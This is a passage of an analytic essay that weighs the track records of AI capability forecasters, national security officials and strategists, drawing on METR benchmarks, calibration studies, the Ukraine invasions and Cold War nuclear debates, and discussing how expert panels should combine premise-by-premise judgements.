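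A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that extrapolations of METR's results at 80% success give time horizons 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of METR's newer tasks also need judgement. When models designed evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So forecasters clearly underestimated the speed of progress on tasks with checkable answers, but the evidence about other work is weaker.

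In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the institute's panel, compares several groups' predictions with what had happened by October 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress slightly too early, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, but anyone can look up most of the results.

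AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The median member of the institute's panel was less far off, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters put the chance of this happening that year at only 5%. AI seems to have solved one in September, Todd writes, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a co-author of MAIM, was among the few who had predicted such progress, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus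 called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is a reason to take his next forecast about AI seriously, but it isn't evidence for or against his view of deterrence.

Some forecasts overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalls thinking that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August 2025, which it did not. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters have underestimated how well models do on tests, but not how fast the economy changes, which matters for grand strategies that assume a lead in AI would quickly become a military or economic one.

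The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey results on AGI need careful reading because they are forecasts of what a panel will say. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if they did. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel because it had presented a similar question as if it were directly about AI.

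Some forecasters have already corrected for their past mistakes, and moving the 2050 date earlier to correct for them again would count the same error twice. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did. Between the panel's first survey in 2025 and the one in spring 2026, they raised their estimate of how much impact AI will have by 2040. They now expect an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2028, while the experts expect it in 2030.

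### National security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest public study of how well officials judge uncertainty. It covers 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, nearly all of them students at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

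Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true only about 58% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If statements given 90% are true 58% of the time, their average score is 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Answering 50% to every question guarantees a score of 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

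The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But they were far too confident, and nearly all of them (96%) would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain.

Friedman also tested a remedy. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent an average of two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier officials had been. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 in the control group, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is impressive for two minutes of reading, but the trained officials still did worse than a person who always says 50%. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so he could not measure how long the effect lasts.

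The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were considering. Friedman asked half of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions the average total was 110%. The wording of a strategic premise could therefore raise the probability officials assign to it. Someone consulting a former official about Delaney's sabotage premise might ask one day how likely China is to attack and another day how likely it is to hold back, then check whether the answers add up to 100%.

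There are good reasons not to apply these figures mechanically. The officials answered quickly and alone, whereas governments usually make important judgements after research and discussion. People also tend to look more overconfident on hard questions. Friedman summarises earlier studies of real intelligence work, which gave mixed results. Canadian analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts, while 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation showed overconfidence at first and later improved. Friedman's results are most relevant to confident claims that an official makes from experience, without showing any analysis.

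### Political experts and the invasions of Ukraine

Most strategists who write about MAIM are scholars or analysts, and Friedman did not test them. The classic study of such people is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying much the same. On average, the experts were less well calibrated than if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance, and statistical rules that extended recent trends did better than they did. Specialists hardly outperformed well-informed people from other fields.

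Tetlock found larger differences between the people he called hedgehogs, who explained events with one big idea, and those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted them all. The foxes were more accurate, especially on long-range questions. This is a problem for readers of grand strategy, because a paper that derives everything from one mechanism is easier to follow and remember. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner add that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Many claims about how rivals will respond to superintelligence concern events further away than that.

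Polls of international relations scholars give more specific evidence. In February 2014 the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) Project asked scholars whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine's political crisis. The poll closed on 27 February, and the next day Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol. Only 14% of 905 scholars had said yes, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention*. Scholars who studied security or Russia did somewhat better than the rest, and those at the 25 most prestigious institutions did worst. The article warns against reading much into one event, since a person who expects war in every crisis would have been right about this one.

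The project polled scholars again between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022. Asked whether Russia would use force within a year against Ukraine's military or in new parts of Ukraine's territory, 56% said yes, 20% said no, and 24% did not know. Of those who chose a side, 74% were right. A separate group answered a question about Taiwan, and 69% correctly said that China would not use force there. The project contacted 4,798 scholars for the poll, and only about 16% responded (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*).

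The scholars did much better than in 2014, but the question was easier than it looks in hindsight. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* points out that the pollsters never asked about a full-scale invasion, and that a limited clash would have made "yes" correct. In most of the published forecasts that did address a full-scale invasion, experts thought it unlikely. Driedger and Polianskii (2023) surveyed these forecasts in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* and found a common argument that an invasion would harm Russia and its rulers far more than it helped them, so President Putin would not invade. The experts were right about the harm, but they did not see how willing the Russian leadership had become to take risks, or how badly it misjudged the West and Ukraine. Driedger and Polianskii say they made the same mistake themselves.

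Officials did better on that question. Western intelligence agencies saw signs of a possible attack from late 2021 and announced their conclusions, as Cohen and O'Brien (2024) describe in *The Russia-Ukraine War*. They had information that scholars lacked. But officials in both Washington and Moscow greatly overestimated the Russian army's strength relative to Ukraine's, so good intelligence about a government's plans did not make them good judges of how the war would go. In a crisis over AI, a former intelligence officer might know more than a scholar about whether China was preparing sabotage, but not about whether it would work.

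### How the two groups' errors differ

Capability forecasters have mostly erred in one direction, expecting AI to reach a given level later than it did. Strategists' errors lean less clearly one way. The officials in Friedman's study were too quick to say yes, and he suggests that the same bias may lead analysts to overrate the chance of change. But most scholars failed to foresee Russia's 2014 intervention in Ukraine, and many analysts thought the full invasion of 2022 unlikely. Tetlock's experts and Friedman's officials were both overconfident, whichever answer they gave.

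These errors call for different corrections. If a forecaster says that AI will probably automate its own research by 2032, the record is some reason to consider earlier dates. If a strategist says there is a 90% chance that Beijing would back down, the record is a reason to move the estimate towards 50%, though not to think that strategists consistently overestimate or underestimate Beijing's aggression. Friedman suggests treating such a claim as closer to 60% before using it in any calculation.

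Forecasters are overconfident too. Friedman notes that in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics, events that participants gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. Their error was much smaller than the officials', but the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison can't show how much better calibrated forecasters are.

Even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Driedger and Polianskii recommend that analysts keep asking what a war would cost, but combine that question with detailed knowledge of the leaders involved and consider several possible causes. The argument that China would never dare to attack an American data centre has the same form as the argument that Putin would never dare to invade. The argument about China may still be correct, but it needs evidence about how Xi Jinping and his advisers see the risk.

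### Conditional claims that nobody has scored

Nearly all these records cover questions that were settled within a few years. Many premises in AI grand strategy are conditional, such as the premise that China would attack if the US came close to superintelligence. Nobody can score such a forecast unless its condition comes true, which may never happen. Even then, one case would be far too little to show which of two experts is the better judge. If one had given an attack a 60% chance and the other 30%, an attack would have been only twice as likely on the first expert's view as on the second's.

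Scott Alexander, who writes about forecasting, points out that even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Suppose that whenever China attacks, the US slows its AI programme. The attack might cause the slowdown, or China might attack only when Washington is already divided and about to slow down. Someone deciding whether to threaten sabotage needs to know which is true, but cannot learn that from an ordinary conditional forecast.

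Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This will show whether forecasters can tell causes from coincidences in a game, but researchers can't rerun a real crisis between Washington and Beijing to test them the same way.

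Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit the largest dangers badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. For AI strategy, the best substitutes may be smaller conditional questions whose conditions often come true, such as how China will respond if the US tightens its chip controls again. An expert who does well on ten of those has earned some trust on the eleventh, but that record is weaker evidence about responses to a bid for superintelligence, which would be a far larger provocation.

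Past overconfidence is probably a better guide to unprecedented cases than the direction of past errors. Friedman found overconfidence in every group of officials and in almost every subject. Forecasters' tendency to underestimate the pace of AI progress depends on how the technology happened to develop after 2022, and could reverse if money or electricity ran short.

### Interests, donors and self-selection

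Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is whether an expert gains from being believed. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, which are worth more if investors expect rapid progress. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made this stake easy to see. Yet company leaders overestimated the pace of progress only slightly, while superforecasters with no such stake greatly underestimated it. A reader who ignored the leaders because of their interests would have been less well informed about AI. Interests matter more when there is no track record to check, as when a company head argues that a foreign rival must not be allowed to catch up.

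Independent evaluators have a different problem, because they need the companies' cooperation. METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Outsiders can therefore see little of the evidence behind METR's suggestion that AI may have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic.

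Strategists also have funders. The RAND initiative behind the volume by Kreps and colleagues lists among its donors Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies, all of whom have also paid for work on AI safety. RAND states that donors have no influence over findings, and the volume gives this some support, since Fearon argues in his chapter that people have exaggerated AGI's threat to nuclear deterrence. Donors can more easily influence which questions get studied. Without money from people who expect AGI, fewer scholars of deterrence would be writing about it. Scholars who think the subject is a distraction would also be less likely to apply for such funding.

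Members of a field can also share a view because people who already held it were more likely to join. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 students believe AGI is near, and that 10% of them go to work on AI safety, compared with 2% of the other 500. The field then has 50 believers and 10 doubters, so a survey would find that 83% of its members expect AGI soon, even though nobody has learned anything by working there. Security studies may similarly attract people who already think that military force decides most things. In the 2022 TRIP poll, about three-quarters of the international relations scholars who stated a party preference were Democrats or leaned that way, and about 4% were Republicans or leaned Republican. That could affect their judgement of a Republican president's threats more than their judgement of Russia.

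A reader can partly correct for self-selection by looking for people who changed their minds after entering a field or reached conclusions unwelcome to their colleagues. Greenblatt's report that progress in 2025 was slower than he had thought possible is useful for this reason.

### Agreement that adds little

Goldman also lists agreement among experts, but he shows that the number who agree can mislead. It matters whether the second expert would have disagreed if the first had been wrong. Suppose a reader gives a one-in-three chance to AGI arriving by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 2. A forecaster predicts that it will, and the reader thinks this prediction is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds become 3 to 2, or 60%. If an equally reliable strategist independently reaches the same date, the odds rise to 9 to 2, or about 82%. If the strategist, however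 distinguished, took the date from the forecaster, the chance stays at 60%.

Much agreement about AI timelines may be of the second kind. The RAND volume begins by stating that humanity is approaching the ability to build AGI, then turns to what states will do about it. That is a sensible division of work, but it means readers should not treat the volume's strategists as further evidence that AGI is approaching. Some do bring their own views. Kreps, for example, expected full AGI only after 15 to 30 years.

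Forecasters borrow from one another as well. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and business people repost METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many workers, and the *AI 2027* team called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff, concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. His reasoning about what follows from that, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), is his own. But METR's finding and Davidson's shorter timeline both draw on the same partly redacted report, so treating them as separate pieces of evidence counts that report twice.

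The same doubt applies to the 56% of scholars in TRIP's poll who expected Russia to use force in 2022. The poll opened after Western governments had begun to publicise their intelligence, so some of these scholars may have been repeating what officials had said. They would have been right to do so, but their answers would show good judgement about whom to believe more than skill at predicting Russia. One can ask strategists who give a date for AGI where they got it, and whether they would keep it if their source revised its estimate.

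## The nuclear weapons debates as an earlier test of the division

Most claims about a race to superintelligence cannot yet be checked against events, but some comparable claims about nuclear weapons can. From 1945 onwards, natural scientists and strategists also argued over which of them was qualified to make such claims.

### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists chaired by James Franck warned the US government that it could not keep its lead by secrecy. They wrote that Soviet physicists knew enough to repeat the work within a few years, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz also argued that other countries would need only a few years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought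 the Soviet Union might need as many as 20. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Franck's committee reported.

Groves was a soldier, but his claim was about Soviet capability. He doubted that the Soviet Union could find enough high-grade uranium ore or that its industry could build a bomb. He had built the American plants and knew more about industrial work than most physicists did, while the scientists knew better how little of the physics was secret. But the timing of a Soviet bomb also depended on how much Stalin would spend and what his spies could steal. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. Franck's committee got the date about right, but it had based its reasoning on what Soviet scientists could work out for themselves.

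Scientists also made bad forecasts about weapons, so one good forecast does not show that they predicted weapons well. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter listed some of their failures in a 1969 statement to the Senate, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009). At the end of the 1940s eminent scientists had predicted that a hydrogen bomb would not work. In February 1953 a scientific study group expected no Soviet intercontinental missiles before the late 1960s, but the first one flew in 1957. Wohlstetter chose these examples to embarrass scientists he was arguing with, so they are not a fair sample. But the errors are in the same direction as those in most recent AI forecasts, which predicted that advances would come later than they did.

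The Soviet bomb is a better precedent for how long a lead in AI might last than for when superintelligence will arrive. After Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb could work, and forecasters had only to judge how fast a second country could build one. Even for that question the comparison is loose, because Soviet spies stole a design and Soviet industry still had to produce the plutonium. Spies who copied an AI model would have the finished product, though their government would need enough chips to run it.

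### Snow's certainty and Wohlstetter's reply

In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that if states went on making nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty, and said that a sane person would prefer an arms-control agreement, which carried only risks. No nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since then.

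Snow presented his forecast as a statistical truth. It is true that an event with the same chance of happening every year will almost certainly happen eventually, but the ten-year limit depends on how large that chance is. Being 95% sure of an explosion within a decade means putting the chance at about 26% a year. No one could calculate that chance from physics, because it depended on safety locks, how officers handled the weapons and what leaders did in a crisis. The quiet decade that followed is strong evidence against 26%, since at that rate it had only a 5% chance of occurring. It is much weaker evidence against a risk of 2% a year, at which a quiet decade had an 82% chance.

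Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had become a strategist at RAND, attacked prophecy by scientists in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", which *Foreign Affairs* published in 1963. He mainly argued that authority in natural science does not carry over to strategy. To choose a nuclear strategy, a government has to know how its forces would work under attack, what the alternatives would cost and how an adversary would respond. Physicists can supply some of the facts, such as how much blast a concrete silo will withstand. The other questions require their own study and evidence, and a physicist who has not studied them has only a layperson's opinion. Scientists are reliable in the laboratory because of their methods and data, most of which they do not use when they predict a war.

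Zarate and Sokolski quote another warning of Wohlstetter's from the same year, that people should distrust sweeping predictions that come "tied to a prescription". He applied it both to hawks who said that America must destroy the Russians or be destroyed and to people who said that the world must disarm or perish. An attached prescription is a good reason to check a prediction but a weak reason to reject it, because an engineer who finds a crack in a dam will also tell people to leave the valley.

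The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised three presidents on weapons, made the scientists' case in a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Alain Enthoven, a former head of systems analysis at the Pentagon, had complained that he could rarely get strictly scientific advice from scientists or strictly military advice from soldiers. Garwin thought this complaint reduced people to their labels, and that a doctorate in physics was no reason to ignore what someone had learned in decades of military and technical work. He also thought that professional analysts studied a few options in too much depth and overlooked others, which physicists often pointed out. For example, analysts had spent years comparing different forces for hunting submarines and had almost completely neglected mines.

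Garwin's first point is compatible with Wohlstetter's principle, because it bases a scientist's authority on experience of the subject, which Garwin had and many petition signatories did not. His second point is about proposing options, which takes less authority than judging them because other people can check the proposals.

Scientists could also claim some success on a strategic question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) recalls that scientists opposed to missile defence had urged a treaty against it throughout the 1960s, while some supporters of missile defence said that Moscow would never agree to one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1972. The federation was judging its own side's record, but Doty (1972) gives its claim some support. He writes in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific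 Advice?* that Soviet opinion began to shift in about 1967, helped, he believes, by several years of private discussions. Scientists who took part in such talks had evidence about Soviet thinking that they could not have got from laboratory work.

Even if physicists lack authority on strategy, strategists may lack it too. Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that the academic strategists had no science of their own. Herman Kahn, one of the best known, gave figures for the dead in a "likely" nuclear attack that ranged from 2 million to 90 million, without explaining his choice. Thomas Schelling had found that two volunteers who could not communicate often agreed on how to divide $100, and he drew lessons from this for limiting wars. Morton Deutsch reached the opposite conclusion from similar experiments in which he made volunteers feel something like real hostility.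 Green thought that, apart from military secrets, a competent intellectual could follow everything in the strategic debate. His claim goes too far on questions about how particular forces operate, which Wohlstetter had studied for years. It is fairer on predictions of how leaders would behave in a nuclear war, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought one.

Snow's failure is a weak reason to dismiss AI researchers who warn that an AI might escape its developers' control. People or faulty mechanisms set off a nuclear bomb, whereas an advanced AI might pursue aims of its own, and whether it would is partly a question about machine learning. Wohlstetter's argument applies better to researchers who say that a war over AI is inevitable.

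### How many Minuteman missiles would survive

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptors meant mainly to protect the silos of Minuteman, the chief American land-based nuclear missile. Safeguard's supporters feared that by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union could destroy nearly all 1,000 Minutemen with a new force of large SS-9 missiles. That August the system survived the critical Senate vote by 51 to 50.

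George Rathjens, a scientist who had evaluated weapons for the government, told senators that even if the Soviet force grew as fast as the Pentagon feared, a quarter of the Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise attack. Wohlstetter calculated about 5%. They compared notes and found they agreed on the number of SS-9s (500), their accuracy and their overall reliability. They also agreed that each missile would carry several warheads aimed at different silos. They disagreed on how powerful those warheads would be, how much blast a silo could withstand, and whether the attacker could replace missiles that failed. Wohlstetter's statement has enough detail to follow the gap between their estimates step by step.

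| Assumptions | Minutemen surviving |
|---|---|
| Rathjens: four 1-megaton warheads per SS-9, silos two-thirds stronger than the official estimate, no replacement of failed missiles | 25% |
| Three 5-megaton warheads per SS-9, official silo strength, no replacement | 16% |
| The same, but the attacker replaces missiles that fail before or during launch | 8–9% |
| Wohlstetter: the same, but the attacker also replaces about half of those that fail later | About 5% |

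Replacing failed missiles matters because an attacker who does not know which ones have failed will leave some silos untouched. The real reliability figure was secret, but suppose that three-quarters of the missiles work and that a working warhead has a 99% chance of destroying its silo. The attacker has 1,500 warheads, enough to aim two at each of half the silos and one at each of the rest. About 7% of the silos targeted twice survive and 26% of those targeted once, or 16% overall. If the attacker could replace every failure at once, its 1,125 working warheads would be enough to hit every silo, and only about 1% of the silos would survive.

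Wohlstetter called such replacement a familiar technique. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to think either country used it, and Garwin pointed out that the US had considered such a scheme for Minuteman and rejected it. An SS-9 might need hours to adjust to a new target. But the dispute over replacement was not decisive, because by Wohlstetter's account an SS-9 could carry more than four 1-megaton warheads, and with the number in the secret estimates, only about 7% of Minutemen would survive even without replacement.

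Both men assumed that the SS-9s would carry multiple warheads, and this may have mattered more. If each of the 500 SS-9s had carried a single warhead, at least half of the Minutemen would have survived, however strong their silos were. In 1971 Rathjens wrote that he would now raise his estimate of how many would survive, because the Soviet Union looked less likely to have effective multiple warheads on all its SS-9s by the mid-1970s. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had told the Senate in 1969 that uncertainty about how many such missiles there would be was vastly more important than the differences between the calculations.

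Panofsky also said that the Soviet authorities' caution in considering an attack mattered most, since they could never be sure how reliable their own missiles were. Here a physicist was raising a strategic premise, while the strategist was defending a figure about blast and engineering. The labels were also unclear, because Rathjens had for years listed operations analysis, the mathematical study of military and other operations, as one of his specialities. Sending every technical question to the scientists and every strategic one to Wohlstetter would have missed much of what each side knew.

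### The 1971 inquiry

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, to which he belonged, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The opponents declined to take part. A committee of six reported in 1971. According to Doty, it praised Wohlstetter for doing his homework and severely criticised Rathjens for errors and for bias in some of his assumptions. Joseph Alsop, in a hostile column reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971), adds that the committee found the opponents' analyses often misleading and accused them of confusing the roles of analyst and advocate.

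The committee did have real mistakes to find. Rathjens admitted that he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile. Wohlstetter had already exposed a worse mistake by Ralph Lapp, another critic of Safeguard, who calculated that 76% of the Minutemen would survive. Lapp had assumed the attacker would aim two warheads at each silo it attacked and leave most silos alone, although a single warhead was almost sure to destroy its target. The attacker would have destroyed nearly twice as many silos by aiming each second warhead at a different one.

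Critics objected to the procedure. None of the six people whom the committee faulted belonged to the society, and five members of its council protested that the society had no right to act as a court. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, replied that statisticians may criticise bad statistics by non-statisticians. That is a good defence of criticising published calculations, but it does not justify judging people's professional ethics without agreed rules.

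Their more important objection was that the inquiry had judged the wrong question. Doty lists three questions the Senate had to answer: whether Minuteman needed protection, whether Safeguard could provide it, and whether the system was worth the political drawbacks and risk. Supporters of Safeguard had concentrated on the need, and opponents on whether the system would work. The inquiry dealt almost entirely with the need, so it examined the supporters' strongest argument and left out most of the opponents' case. Doty complains that even on the need, it did not examine whether American submarines and bombers could still deter an attack if Minuteman failed.

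Garwin explained why the omission mattered. Minuteman would not need Safeguard against a few SS-9s, and many SS-9s would overwhelm Safeguard. If the number that would overwhelm it was only, say, 10% above the number that made it necessary, the Soviet Union could hardly have built a force against which Safeguard was useful, even if it had tried. The attacker could also target the two radars without which Safeguard could not defend any Minutemen. Garwin compared Safeguard to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber for a 300-foot descent. In 1970 the Defense Department conceded that the threat might outgrow the system. Safeguard's only site became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it, though by then the 1972 treaty had changed what the system could be used for.

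Edie defended the narrow scope, writing that the committee knew its limits and that a review of all the testimony on American defences would have been far beyond its means. The committee admitted in its report that the debate had neglected how much protection Minuteman needed once other surviving forces were counted, and called this "a basic failure to deal with a most fundamental issue". But it gave the matter less than two pages, compared with 63 pages of detailed criticism. By Doty's account, the *Wall Street Journal* saw the report as a vindication of Wohlstetter, and several people with policy experience in other fields thought it made a strong case against the scientists. The committee's careful checking had impressed them, but they did not know the technology and so were poorly placed to notice what the committee had not examined.

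The same could happen with AI. An inquiry might find that a forecaster had misread a benchmark, and readers might conclude that the forecaster's opponents were right about racing China, even though the benchmark could not show that. To guard against this kind of error in Congress, Doty proposed that committees hire a small, balanced panel of technical consultants, who would suggest witnesses, question them and demand written answers to any questions the hearing left open. Such a panel could have asked Rathjens about his silo calculations and also asked Wohlstetter whether Safeguard would work.

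A panel would have a harder task with AI. In 1969 both sides used the same formulas for blast damage and could count the silos, so they could trace a fivefold difference between their estimates to a few assumptions. Forecasters have no agreed formula for estimating a state's chance of disarming its rival from a model's abilities, and two who disagree may be unable to find where their reasoning diverges. The scientists who opposed Safeguard had also learned much of what they knew in government service, and some still had access to secret estimates. Much of the best evidence about AI now belongs to companies that sell it, so a panel would need their permission, or a law, to see it.

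## Combining the estimates premise by premise

A panel like the one Doty wanted would have given senators a better answer to each question about Safeguard, but the senators would still have had to combine the answers. Voting on both the premises and the conclusion is the obvious method, but it can produce a contradiction. Suppose three advisers are considering a crash programme to build superintelligence. Assume for simplicity that it succeeds if and only if two premises are true: it would finish well before any rival (the timeline premise), and China would not wreck it first (the escalation premise).

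| | Timeline premise | Escalation premise | Programme succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | True | True | True |
| Adviser B | True | False | False |
| Adviser C | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each adviser is consistent, yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List 2005) describes the same pattern in a committee of experts on air pollution. List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it lets each person hold any consistent set of views, gives everyone equal weight, and settles each proposition in the same way, by the votes on that proposition alone.

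A group therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the conclusion, which is a conclusion-based procedure, or vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which is a premise-based procedure. In List's "distributed premise-based procedure", specialists vote only on their own premise, and the group derives the conclusion from their verdicts. This is a voting version of premise-by-premise deference, in which a person accepts the relevant expert group's judgment on each premise and derives the conclusion themselves.

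| Procedure | Timeline premise | Escalation premise | Programme succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on everything | True | True | False (a contradiction) |
| Conclusion-based | No judgement | No judgement | False |
| Premise-based | True | True | True |
| Distributed: A judges the timeline, B escalation | True | False | False |
| Distributed: B judges the timeline, C escalation | True | True | True |

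The same three opinions can produce a verdict for or against the programme, depending on the procedure, who counts as a specialist, and which propositions the advisers vote on. If they voted on the timeline premise and the conclusion, they would accept the premise and reject the conclusion. They would then have to infer that China would wreck the programme, which two of the three deny.

### When specialising pays

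List compares the procedures by how often they find the truth. Suppose each adviser judges each premise correctly with probability r, whether the premise is true or false. An adviser recognises a true conclusion only if they judge both premises correctly, which happens with probability r². If r is below about 0.71, r² is below one half, so most advisers will miss a true conclusion, and adding more advisers makes a vote on the conclusion less likely to recognise it. With three premises, the threshold rises to 0.79.

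If r is 0.65, for example, a panel of 11 recognises a true conclusion about 30% of the time when it votes on the conclusion, and 72% of the time when it votes on the premises. With 101 members, the figures are about 6% and over 99%. But a panel that votes on the conclusion rarely accepts a false one. A government asking whether a disarming nuclear strike would work might reasonably prefer to have its panel vote this way.

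Dividing the panel into specialists may make members more reliable on the premise they specialise in, but fewer people then judge each premise, so individual errors are less likely to cancel out. List calculates how reliable specialists must be for the gain to outweigh the loss.

| Reliability before specialising | Reliability needed with 2 premises, 50 people | With 3 premises, 51 people | With 4 premises, 52 people |
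|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5281 | 0.5343 | 0.5394 |
| 0.60 | 0.6393 | 0.6682 | 0.6915 |
| 0.75 | 0.8315 | 0.8776 | 0.9098 |

With 50 people and two premises, specialising makes the majority more accurate if it raises individual reliability from 0.60 to above 0.6393. At 0.6393, a majority of 25 specialists and a majority of 50 generalists are each right a little over 92% of the time.

Four percentage points is a small improvement, and data-centre engineers surely do better than that when they estimate how long a damaged training run would take to restore. It is less clear that specialists on world politics do, since those in Tetlock's study were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders. When specialists are only that slightly more accurate on a premise, a reader may do better to ask the whole panel.

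### Right answers for wrong reasons

In *Democracy and Argument*, the philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz ask whether a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion. They prove that voting on the premises is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, meaning with a correct majority on every premise. If only the final answer matters, voting on the conclusion can do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the conclusion is unlikely to be true.

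Suppose three advisers are each right about a given premise 60% of the time, and each of two independent premises has an even chance of being true. A vote on the conclusion gives the right answer 73% of the time, and a vote on the premises 71%. But an adviser who rejected every proposal unread would be right 75% of the time, because the conclusion needs both premises and is therefore usually false. The vote on the conclusion does better here because it leads to more rejections, which doesn't show better judgment. It reaches the right answer for the right reasons only 30% of the time, compared with 42% for the vote on the premises.

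A government's reason for rejecting a crash programme affects what it should do next. It can wait if it rejected the programme because the technology is far off, but it may want to protect its data centres if the reason was that China would attack.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also point out two weaknesses of voting on premises. First, whoever drafts the list of premises can influence the result by choosing how finely to divide them. Suppose one adviser expects China to use hackers, another expects missiles, and a third expects no attack. If they vote on "China will use hackers" and "China will use missiles" separately, a majority rejects each, but a majority accepts "China will use one or the other". Second, members can vote insincerely. An adviser who opposes the race to superintelligence could vote against the timeline premise, despite believing it, to block the conclusion.

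De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, are more favourable to voting on premises. They find that it uses members' information better than voting on the outcome in a group of any finite size, provided the members are rational and want the same thing. In their model people vote to help the group succeed, so they can allow for the bias towards no that Bovens and Rabinowicz's voters ignore. However, the advantage almost always becomes marginal when many people give independent opinions. The choice of procedure should therefore matter more to a reader consulting five specialists than to one surveying thousands.

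### When everyone has read the same report

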